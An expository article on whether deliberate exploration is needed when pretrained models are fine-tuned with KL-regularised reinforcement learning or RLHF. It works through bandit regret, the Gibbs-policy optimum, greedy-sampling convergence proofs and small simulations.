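# Whether exploration is needed when pretrained models are fine-tuned with regularised reinforcement learning or RLHF

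## What exploration is, and what the regularised objective asks for

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its choices from numerical rewards. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out how much reward they bring. The learner receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so if it always takes the one that currently looks best, it can fail to discover a better one. Most of the classical theory therefore treats some deliberate exploration as a basic part of RL.

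Developers also use RL to fine-tune large pretrained models, such as language models already trained on a great deal of text, so that their answers score higher. The scores may come from people who compare answers, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Unlike in the classical case, the pretrained model already produces varied and often good answers, and the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from that model. Whether deliberate exploration is still needed, or ordinary sampling from the model is enough, depends largely on what "needed" means.

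### A learner that gets stuck

The simplest setting for the problem is the multi-armed bandit. The learner has a fixed set of actions, each with an unknown average reward. In every round it picks one action and sees only that action's reward.

A learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0; action B gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. The learner tries each once, then always takes the action with the higher average so far. One time in ten (0.2 × 0.5), A gives 0 and B gives 1 on these first tries. A's average is then 0. B's average will drift down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it already includes one success. The learner therefore takes B in every later round and never makes the further try of A that it would need to correct the mistake.

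Regret is the usual measure of such failures. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum, over T rounds, of the gap in value between the best policy and the policy the learner used. The learner loses 0.3 on average in each round it spends on B, and it gets stuck there with probability 0.1, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.03 a round for ever. This growth is linear, which theorists count as failure. A learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

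More initial tries do not fix this, because with k tries of each action, the chance that A fails every time is 0.2 to the power k, which is never zero. Randomness is not enough by itself either, since it has to make the learner try actions it knows little about. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that re-estimates each action in every round by resampling, with replacement, from the rewards it has seen. This learner behaves randomly, but if an action's history is a single 0, every resample gives 0. The paper proves that the regret can still be linear with two actions.

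*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when the always-take-the-best learner fails, in problems where the learner knows a finite list of possible reward functions. It fails when the list contains a decoy, which is a false reward function that ranks some bad action as the best but is correct about that action's reward. In the example above, the function that assigns a reward of 0.5 to B and 0.3 to A is a decoy. Once the learner settles on B, everything it observes fits the decoy. If the list contains no decoy, the learner succeeds, and its regret grows only logarithmically.

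They find decoys in almost all instances of several common bandit problems. But when each round comes with a context that changes which action is best, greedy learning can succeed or fail, and varied contexts help it succeed. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds that with enough actions, a greedy learner does some exploration without a separate mechanism for it. So even in classical theory, deliberate exploration is not always necessary.

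Where exploration is necessary, the crudest method is to occasionally take a uniformly random action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is wasteful. Suppose a learner has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The second action is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be the best of all, but random exploration tries the second and third equally often.

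An optimistic learner makes better use of its trials. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total, as upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods do. With a bonus of two standard errors, the first action scores about 0.63 and the third about 0.84, so the learner tries the third. Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through randomness. In each round, the learner draws one plausible average reward per action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best, which here is about 82% for the first, 18% for the third and practically zero for the second. Both methods explore deliberately, in that they steer trials towards actions because those actions are uncertain.

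### Fine-tuning as a bandit problem

A contextual bandit is a bandit in which the learner sees some context before it chooses an action. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) both treat fine-tuning as a contextual bandit. The context is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the reward r(x, y) is the response's score. The policy π is the model, which gives each possible response to a prompt a probability π(y | x).

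A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one could also treat each token as an action. The next state is then the text so far plus the new token, which leaves only the reward unknown. Foster and colleagues point out that this view is therefore statistically equivalent to treating the whole response as one action.

In the bandit view, each response is one action. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^517 possible responses of a hundred tokens. A learner cannot try them all, so it has to rely on rewards that follow some pattern across responses, and on the model it started from.

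That starting model is the reference policy, π_ref, also called the base model. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference rarely gives. A large η makes departures cheap, so it means weak regularisation. Many papers write β for 1/η, and Xiong and colleagues, confusingly, use the letter η for what others call β.

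Xiong and colleagues give practical reasons for the penalty. A policy that maximises only reward is typically deterministic, and the reward is never exactly right. In their example, a policy that maximises a safety score tends to refuse every question. A flawed learned reward model can lead to worse behaviour, such as endlessly repeating pleasing but irrelevant words.

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

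Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)), summed over all responses y

π_η(y) = π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z

Taking the logarithm of the second line and solving for the reward gives r(y) = (1/η) [ln(π_η(y) / π_ref(y)) + ln Z]. Substitute this for the reward in J, and the terms in π_ref cancel. What remains is

J(π) = (1/η) ln Z − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_η)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_η. So π_η, the Gibbs policy, is the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_η). Regularised regret is the sum of this shortfall over the rounds.

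The same solution applies outside language. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states it for diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise step by step.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The Gibbs policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to one.

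| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at η = 1 | Optimum at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.163 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.834 |

At η = 1, the probability of the best response rises only from 1% to about 2%. At η = 10 it gets most of the probability, but the second response still appears about one time in six. The optimal policy is random even though the calculation takes the rewards as known. A policy that always gave the best response would incur a penalty of ln(100)/η. At η = 10 it scores 0.54, against 0.56 for the Gibbs policy. At η = 1 it scores −3.6, far worse than the unchanged model's 0.155.

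In fine-tuning, the natural counterpart of "take the action with the best estimate" is to draw responses from the Gibbs policy of the current reward estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. This is called greedy sampling, although it is random and does not pick out a single top response. Suppose an unlucky draw has left the learner with an estimate of 0 for the third response, while its other two estimates are correct. At η = 1 greedy sampling still produces the third response about once in 120 draws, and at η = 10 about once in 4,400. Unlike the stuck learner, this one will eventually sample the response again, and proofs that greedy sampling converges start from that fact. Variety that comes only from the randomness of the policy being trained is called passive exploration. Its weakness, as the example shows, is that a weaker penalty means a longer wait after a bad estimate.

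The Gibbs policy also gives probability zero to any response whose reference probability is zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, because the function that turns their outputs into probabilities gives every token a positive one, but very small probabilities are a problem in practice. Suppose one response has reward 1 and reference probability 10^−12, while all others have reward 0. At η ≈ 27.6, the optimal policy produces that response half the time. But a learner that samples from the reference would need about a trillion draws to see it once. Until then, it would have no reason to raise the response's probability, unless the rewards of other responses indicated that this one was good.

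The coverage coefficient measures this as the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the probability a target policy assigns to a response to the probability the reference assigns to it. With the Gibbs policy as the target, the coefficient is about 2.3 in the table at η = 1 and about 83 at η = 10. In the one-in-a-trillion case it is 5 × 10^11. Foster and colleagues interpret it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the reference to get a high reward by chance. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the coefficient of the Gibbs policy is at most exp(ηR). This bound is often loose. For the table's three responses at η = 10, it is about 22,000, while the coefficient is about 83.

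### Why the reference matters more than the randomness

Older work in RL often uses entropy regularisation, which is closely related to the KL penalty and rewards the policy for being spread out. The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y). If the reference is uniform over N responses, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ln N − H(π), and the objective becomes expected reward plus H(π)/η, minus a constant. Entropy regularisation is therefore KL regularisation with a uniform reference. Uehara and colleagues mention that entropy-regularised policies explore well in ordinary online RL, where an Atari game, for example, offers around ten actions and most of them lead to reasonable outcomes.

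For long text, a uniform reference is a poor target. A policy that always gives a single response y incurs a penalty of ln(1/π_ref(y))/η. In the three-response example, the penalty is 4.6/η for the rarest response. Under a uniform reference over thousand-token responses, it is about 11,900/η for every response, whether a correct proof or a string of random symbols. If good responses receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, η has to reach the logarithm of (all responses / good responses) before good ones make up half of what the optimal policy produces. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives a bound on the shortfall of an entropy-regularised policy. The bound contains the same logarithm, multiplied by the weight of the entropy bonus. The bias from the bonus grows with response length and vocabulary size, and shrinks as good responses become more common. In a synthetic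 problem with 100,000 actions, Shen found that entropy regularisation helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and gave no gain when five or fewer were.

*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an entropy bonus moves a little probability at each step, ε in total, from plausible tokens to the many implausible ones. If one bad token ruins a chain of reasoning, the chance that a chain of T tokens contains no bad token is (1 − ε)^T. With ε at one in a thousand, that chance is 97% for a 32-token answer and less than 2% for a 4,096-token answer.

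Their experiments with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, roughly follow this pattern. On competition mathematics, a mild entropy bonus improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens; with limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every bonus they tried reduced it. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to hit a target, their strongest bonus at 512 tokens reduced accuracy from 64% to almost zero. The assumption that a single mistake is fatal is surely too harsh, since models sometimes correct themselves, but the direction of the effect agrees with a result in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). There, naive entropy regularisation left the distribution over the very first token nearly uniform, with many meaningless tokens near the top.

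None of this settles whether a small entropy bonus is useful in practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites strong results both with and without one. The comparison does explain why a pretrained reference differs so much from a uniform one. The pretrained reference concentrates on coherent text, so the penalty preserves variety among plausible responses.

### Preferences, and when the labels arrive

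In RLHF, developers infer the reward from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. In the three-response example, people would choose the third response over the first 73% of the time and over the second 62% of the time. Developers then choose the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which is enough here because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged.

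In offline RLHF, the learner works from a fixed set of comparisons, typically between responses sampled from the reference policy. In online RLHF, the learner draws new responses from its current policy, obtains new labels for them, refits and repeats. A common pipeline collects preferences once, fits a reward model, and then runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that generates responses throughout training and makes the better-scoring ones more likely in small steps. This pipeline is still offline with respect to human judgement, because the frozen reward model scores the new responses and no new human labels are collected.

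Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It solves the Gibbs formula for the reward, so that r(x, y) equals (1/η) ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The probability of each recorded preference then depends only on the policy and the reference, and training adjusts the policy to make those preferences likely. Xiong and colleagues describe this as training the language model directly as a reward model.

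DPO also has an offline form, which uses a fixed dataset, and an online form. In Foster and colleagues' description of the online form, each round fits the policy to all the data so far, samples two responses to a new prompt from that policy, obtains feedback on them and adds them to the data. No step selects responses for how informative they would be, so the exploration is purely passive.

### Three senses of "needed"

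With these pieces in place, the question of whether exploration is needed splits into three.

Exploration may be needed for the learner to converge at all. The learner stuck on action B fails in this way, and no amount of further data helps it. This failure is much less of a concern in fine-tuning than in the plain bandit, because the Gibbs policy gives some probability to every response to which the reference gives any.

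Exploration may be needed for the learner to converge efficiently. A learner that occasionally tries random actions eventually finds the best one, but it wastes many trials on bad ones. For fine-tuning, Foster and colleagues separately count the rewards or labels the learner requests and the responses it draws from the model, which serve as a proxy for compute. They regard feedback as often the scarcer of the two, since people are slow and formal proof checkers can be expensive to run. A method that needs few labels can still require an impractical amount of compute.

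Finally, exploration may be needed to reach behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produces. Foster and colleagues say, for example, that methods with only passive exploration are unlikely to find a novel and correct proof by chance. In the extreme case, a response has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the reference model. A proof of convergence in the limit can cover this response because its probability is positive, but no laboratory will draw enough samples to see it once.

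## Why sampling from the current estimate converges

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty can converge without deliberate exploration. Several papers since late 2024 prove this for learners that sample from the best policy for their current reward estimate. The proofs rely on assumptions that are standard in bandit theory but idealised for language models. The papers also show that, when the penalty is strong, the number of labels these learners need grows slowly with the desired accuracy.

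### The algorithm

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give the algorithm for preference feedback. The learner has a list of candidate reward functions and starts with the reference policy as its current policy. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy.
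2. A person chooses the better of the two.
3. The learner refits the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the candidate under which the recorded choices were most probable.
4. The Gibbs policy of the fitted reward becomes the current policy.

The last step uses the fitted reward unchanged, so the sampling is greedy. An optimistic learner would add an uncertainty bonus to the fit, or choose the second response to be as informative as possible. Both require working out which reward functions are still plausible given the data, which takes a lot of computation outside simple cases.

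Half of the responses come from the reference policy, so this learner does not rely only on its own improving samples. The theorem's regret counts only the response from the current policy, so the reference responses add nothing to it, although people still have to read them.

### A floor and a ceiling for every response

The guarantee rests on a simple lemma. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let f be any reward function in that range, right or wrong. Its Gibbs policy satisfies

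π_f(y) / π_ref(y) = exp(η f(y)) / Z

The numerator lies between 1 and exp(η). Z is the average of such numerators under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. The ratio is therefore always between exp(−η) and exp(η). At η = 1, a response's probability stays between about 0.37 and 2.72 times its reference value, whatever the fitted reward.

The lower limit prevents the learner from getting stuck. In the earlier two-action example, the stuck learner's estimates were 0 for A and 1 for B. If the reference policy gives both actions equal probability and η is 1, greedy sampling still takes A 27% of the time, so the estimate of A recovers.

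The upper limit also applies to the optimal policy, because that is a Gibbs policy too. The optimal policy therefore cannot put much weight on responses that the reference rarely produces. In the one-in-a-trillion example, a learner at η = 1 that never finds the good response falls short of the optimum by less than two trillionths. It converges without finding that response because finding it would barely improve the objective. Such convergence is not evidence that greedy sampling can reach behaviour the base model almost never shows.

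Together, the two limits serve the purpose of an exploration bonus. In an ordinary bandit, the learner collects data on the actions its estimates favour, which may not include the best action. The optimal policy typically takes a single action, so its probability for that action can exceed the learner's by an unlimited factor, and the bonus makes the learner collect the missing data. With the penalty, data from any past policy already cover the actions of every later policy, including the optimal one, up to a fixed factor.

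### The proof for direct rewards

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a version simple enough to give in full. In their basic setting, the learner draws one response per round from its current policy and receives a noisy reward between 0 and 1. It has M candidate reward functions. Each round, it picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the data so far and switches to that function's Gibbs policy.

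The proof starts by bounding the regret of one round by the error in the reward estimate. That regret is, as before, (1/η) times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the optimal one. Let e(y) be the error of the current estimate, r̂(y) − r(y), and consider the reward functions r + γe as γ runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the Gibbs policy is the optimum, and at γ = 1 it is the learner's policy. Differentiating the divergence from the optimum with respect to γ gives

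η² × γ × Var(e)

where the variance is over responses from the Gibbs policy at that γ. The divergence is zero at γ = 0. By the mean value theorem, its value at γ = 1 therefore equals this derivative at some γ in between. Call the Gibbs policy at that point π′. Since γ is at most 1 and a variance is never larger than a mean square, dividing by η gives

regret in the round ≤ η × E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²], with y drawn from π′

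Learning is faster than in ordinary bandits because the loss depends on the square of the estimation error. The penalised objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so small errors there reduce it very little. Suppose the reference makes two responses equally likely, their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, and the learner estimates the second at 0.4. Without a penalty, the learner would always give the first response and lose 0.1. With the penalty at η = 1, it loses 0.005. If both the gap and the error are half as large, the loss without a penalty halves to 0.05, but the loss with the penalty falls to a quarter, 0.00125.

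The next step shows that the fitted function is accurate on responses like those the learner has already sampled. Compare a candidate's squared error on an observed reward with the squared error of the true function. On average, the candidate does worse by exactly the squared difference between the two functions. A candidate that is badly wrong on the sampled responses thus builds up a deficit that luck is unlikely to hide. The true function is on the list, so the function that fits best has a total squared error no larger than the truth's, and it cannot have built up much of a deficit. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t up to T,

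Σ E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²] ≤ 72 ln(2MT³/δ)

The sum runs over the t − 1 earlier rounds, and in each term y comes from the policy the learner used in that round. The bound on the right does not depend on t, so the average error falls as 1/t.

This accuracy holds under the old policies, but the regret depends on the error under π′. The lemma closes the gap. π′ and each old policy are Gibbs policies of functions between 0 and 1, each within a factor exp(η) of the reference. They are therefore within exp(2η) of one another. The squared error under π′ is at most exp(2η) times the error under any old policy, and hence at most exp(2η) times the average:

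E[(r̂(y) − r(y))²] ≤ 72 exp(2η) ln(2MT³/δ) / (t − 1), with y drawn from π′

An ordinary greedy bandit fails at this point, because accuracy about the action it keeps taking never carries over to one it has dropped.

It remains to add up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from round 2 to round T is at most 1 + ln T, so

total regret ≤ η + 72 η exp(2η) (1 + ln T) ln(2MT³/δ)

The number of rounds enters only through logarithms, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

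The constants in the bound are very loose. With η = 1, a thousand candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on regret is about 410,000 after a million rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy is at most η/8 below the optimum per round, so a learner that never changed it would lose at most 125,000 over the same period. The bound drops below this maximum loss only after about four million rounds. After a billion rounds, the bound is about 840,000, while the maximum loss from keeping the reference policy is 125 million. The theorem is therefore informative about how regret grows, but nearly useless for predicting how many labels a real project needs.

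Wu and colleagues had proved a similar bound that contains the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can fit all past data and still predict the next point badly. It can be large for rich classes of functions. Their proof adds up the learner's uncertainty about each new response. Wang and colleagues instead compare the new policy with the average of the old ones, which replaces the eluder dimension with a factor of ln T. Both bounds also contain a factor exponential in η.

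### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires the true reward function to be on the learner's finite list, though standard arguments extend such results to infinite classes that a finite list can approximate. The learner must find the exact best fit in every round, and prompts must come independently from one fixed distribution. Each response counts as a single action, so the theorem does not cover multi-turn conversations, in which an early reply changes later prompts.

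The learner must also sample exactly from the Gibbs policy, which PPO and DPO only approximate. Exact sampling is fairly easy when regularisation is strong. The learner can draw responses from the reference policy, accepting each with probability exp(η(r̂(y) − 1)), until it accepts one. This takes at most exp(η) draws on average, which is fewer than three at η = 1.

More awkwardly, the proof gives no reason to sample from an improving policy. If every earlier response had come from the reference policy, the factor between the old data and π′ would be exp(η) instead of exp(2η), and the error bound would be tighter. In this argument, the useful variety comes entirely from the reference policy, and sampling from the current policy works because that policy stays close to the reference.

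### From rewards to comparisons

Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change the Gibbs policy, so the proof can subtract the estimate's average error under the reference policy from the estimate. The remaining error is in the difference between the reward for a response from π′ and the reward for a response from the reference policy. The algorithm collects nearly the same kind of pair, with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which is the technical reason for the second draw.

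A fit that predicts people's choices well must also get the reward differences about right, because the logistic function has a slope of at least 1/(2e) when differences lie between −1 and 1. The rest of the argument is unchanged. For the Bradley–Terry model, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order as the one for direct rewards.

Online DPO usually draws both responses from the current policy, so neither theorem covers it as stated. The same argument should still work with a larger constant, because a pair with one response from π′ and one from the reference is at most exp(3η) times as likely as under two draws from an earlier policy. The assumption of exact fitting is more likely to be the obstacle to applying the theorem to DPO.

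Both papers also cover preferences that no reward function can describe. For example, people may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. The general preference model therefore specifies only the probability that one response is preferred to another. Since there is no reward to maximise, the target is the equilibrium of a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, tries to produce the response that people prefer, and is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. The game has a single equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy.

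That policy again has the Gibbs form, with the probability of beating the equilibrium policy in place of the reward. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the same floor and ceiling apply. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling in this model. The best earlier result they cite used optimism and implied regret of order √T. When T is a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14, although the two bounds have different constants.

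### Learning from one batch of comparisons

Offline learners usually have the opposite problem from online ones. If a fixed dataset contains very few examples of a response, one lucky score can make that response look excellent. Theorists therefore recommend pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate.

Wu and colleagues show that the penalised learner can skip this step too. It fits the reward once, by maximum likelihood, and outputs the Gibbs policy of the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

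6 η exp(2η + 1) × C × ln(M/δ) / ε

Here C is a coverage coefficient for pairs, the largest ratio between a pair's probability under two independent draws from the reference model and its probability under the process that produced the dataset. C is 1 if the dataset compares samples from the reference model, but it can be far larger if the samples come from other models, as they do in some public datasets.

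With η = 1, C = 1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 200,000 comparisons to get within 0.01 of the optimum, and twice as many to get within 0.005. In ordinary offline learning the number grows as 1/ε², so halving that gap would take four times as many.

The learner can do without pessimism because the ceiling limits the harm from overestimating a rare response. Even if the response scores very well by luck, the fitted policy can raise its probability by a factor of at most exp(η).

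Online methods tend to beat offline ones in practice. The bounds do not account for this advantage, because both settings need roughly order 1/ε comparisons. It may come from weaker penalties, poorly matched datasets or the approximations used in real training.

### Sampling in two stages

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) had shown a year earlier that the penalty reduces the number of samples needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε once ε is small. Its method doesn't need an uncertainty bonus either. The learner first samples from the reference policy and fits a rough reward, then samples from the Gibbs policy of that reward and fits again.

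Up to a factor that is logarithmic in the size of the reward class, the number of samples they need is of order

max(η² D², η/ε)

where D grows as the reference policy covers other responses less well. The first term pays for a rough estimate across all the relevant responses and does not depend on ε. The second pays for accuracy and does not depend on D. In many offline bounds, by contrast, coverage multiplies the whole cost. With η = 1, D² = 900 and ε = 0.001, the two-stage formula gives 1,000, while a bound proportional to D²/ε gives 900,000.

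Unlike the offline bound, this result gives a reason to collect fresh data. The second batch comes from a policy close to the optimum, so the learner does not need the extra data that poor coverage would require at full accuracy. The scheme is also closer to practice than one that refits after every comparison, because a developer could run it with two rounds of labelling.

This argument depends on D being moderate. Zhao and colleagues argue that pretrained models cover good responses, citing best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. In open-ended conversation, this method is competitive with well-tuned PPO. This evidence comes from ordinary chat, where good answers are common, and may not carry over to hard problems.

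They also prove that, when ε is small, any method needs a number of samples at least on the order of η/ε times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Deliberate exploration, including the use of a bonus, therefore cannot improve on the 1/ε rate and can only reduce the other factors.

### Other preferences and other penalties

The argument so far relies on the formula for the Gibbs policy, which is specific to the KL divergence. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, asked whether other penalties allow equally fast learning. Some researchers use the chi-squared divergence to limit over-optimisation of a flawed reward. Tsallis entropy can produce policies that give most responses zero probability, so there is no longer a positive floor on each response's probability.

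Lee and colleagues describe each response by a list of d numbers, its features. The probability that one response beats another is a function, such as the logistic, of a score that depends on both lists and changes sign when the responses are swapped. This model can represent cycles. For example, if three responses are equally spaced around a circle and the score is the sine of the angle from the first response in a pair to the second, each response beats the next one round the circle about 70% of the time.

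They show that a greedy policy's shortfall is again at most a constant times the squared estimation error. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. It bounds the shortfall by the estimation error times the distance between the learned policy and the opponent that would exploit it best, plus a term in the squared error. Strong convexity limits that distance to a constant times the square root of the shortfall. If a quantity X is at most c × √X × error, then it is at most c² × error², which is why the final bound depends on the squared error.

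The regret bound for greedy sampling grows as η d⁴ (ln T)². The proof assumes that the features of the available responses cover all directions, and the bound grows as this coverage gets worse. The fast rate therefore comes from the curvature of the penalty, and KL divergence is one example of a penalty with this curvature. But without the likelihood-ratio lemma, the proof needs some other assumption about coverage.

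*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), by the researchers who proved the greedy sampling theorem for preferences, analyses sampling under a wider family of penalties, the f-divergences. These measure the difference between two distributions and include the KL and chi-squared divergences.

### Simulations

Both papers on greedy sampling test it against optimism in small synthetic problems. Wu and colleagues used six fixed actions and a new random context in each round, with each action and context represented by five numbers. They set η to 1 and repeated each run five times. For the Bradley–Terry model, the optimistic learners added an uncertainty bonus with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. Regret grew at about the same rate with and without the bonus, and greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret. In further runs at η = 1, 2 and 3, greedy sampling converged each time.

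Their comparison for general preferences is less informative. The full optimistic method was too hard to compute, so the baseline's second response is the best of one or three candidates from the current policy. With one candidate, this is just another ordinary sample. In the Bradley–Terry runs, rewards computed with the recipe in the paper's appendix would average about 3, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes, unless the code rescales them.

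Wang and colleagues used direct rewards, with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than an optimistic learner at small and moderate η, but the optimistic learner did better at large η.

The two papers thus disagree about which method does better when the penalty is strong. Neither result settles the question, because the papers use different types of feedback and build the bonus differently, and a bonus that is too large makes a learner waste trials. Neither paper tests a language model, and Wu and colleagues call for larger experiments.

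### When the variety comes from the contexts

Greedy learning had worked in some bandit problems before anyone studied it in fine-tuning, but for a different reason. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017), a learner sees a list of features in each round, such as a patient's measurements, and chooses an action, such as a treatment. Each action's expected reward is a linear function of the features. The learner always takes the action that looks best given those features, with no randomness or penalty.

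If patients vary enough, different treatments look best for different patients. Each treatment is then given to a varied group, so its estimate improves without any experiments. The paper assumes that however a line through the origin divides the feature space, the patients on each side still vary in every direction. Under this condition, greedy choice has logarithmic regret if there are two treatments and a limit on how often they are nearly tied.

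The condition is demanding and fails whenever the rewards include a constant term, because one treatment can then look better for everybody and the learner may never correct a bad estimate of the other. For such cases, the paper proposes an algorithm that starts greedily and begins to explore if it finds that its data are not varied enough.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) assumes less about the contexts. An adversary may choose them, but a little random noise is then added to each. This noise is enough for greedy choice to achieve regret of order √T, though in one version of the problem the learner first needs some initial data.

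In these results the variety comes from outside the learner, whereas in the fine-tuning theorems it comes from the policy. The proofs of those theorems hold even if every round has the same prompt, a case where greedy choice in an ordinary bandit can get stuck. The fine-tuning theorems need less variety in the prompts because the penalised learner has an easier target. It approaches a randomised policy near the one it started from, while a greedy learner with varied contexts approaches the best action for each context.

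A language model in training gets variety from both the policy's randomness and varied prompts, but none of these proofs combines the two. As η grows, the policy becomes less random, and the prompts become the main source of passive exploration.

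## How the guarantees change as regularisation weakens

Greedy sampling converges for any fixed penalty, but it can need very many labels. Its regret bounds contain a factor exponential in η, which grows as the penalty weakens. The size of that factor depends partly on the proof technique, but some exponential dependence on η is unavoidable with purely passive exploration, though an uncertainty bonus can remove it.

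### What the exponential factor means

In the three-response example, a greedy learner that wrongly estimates the third response at 0 takes an average of 71 + 29 exp(η/2) draws to sample it, where the ½ in the exponent is the gap between the learner's estimates for the second and third responses. This is about 120 draws at η = 1, 4,400 at η = 10 and 640,000 at η = 20.

While the mistake lasts, the learner also loses more per round at η = 10 than at η = 1, about 0.18 in the regularised objective compared with about 0.006. Over the average wait for the next draw of the third response, the loss adds up to 785 at η = 10 and 0.7 at η = 1.

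Other mistakes can last even longer. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner sampling from a Gibbs policy may need up to exp(η)/π_ref(y) draws to see a response y. For the third response at η = 10, this limit is 2.2 million draws. The wait in the example is well below the limit because no other response has an estimated reward near 1.

The strength of the regularisation depends on the product of η and the range of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing η by 10 leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. A penalty weight of β = 0.1 with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore gives the same policy as β = 1 with rewards from 0 to 10, so readers need the reward scale as well as β to judge whether the penalty is strong.

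Preference labels add a separate difficulty when the reward range is large, and a stronger penalty does not help with it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove bounds in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that contain a factor exp(2R), where R is the reward range, and they regard such an exponential as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if one response's reward is higher by 10, people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the labels barely reveal whether the difference is 8 or 10.

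### Is the factor exp(η) or exp(2η)?

Wu and colleagues state their online theorems with a factor of exp(η) and remark that they concentrate on how regret grows with T. Wang and colleagues checked the appendix proofs and found larger factors. The table omits constants and a logarithmic factor that all the bounds share; d is the eluder dimension.

| Feedback | Wu and colleagues, theorem | Their appendix, as Wang and colleagues read it | Wang and colleagues, own bound |
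|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewards | – | – | η exp(2η) ln T |
| Bradley–Terry | exp(η) d | η exp(2η) d | η exp(2η) ln T |
| General preferences | exp(η) d | (η exp(3η) + η³ exp(9η)) d | η exp(3η) ln T, or η exp(η) d |

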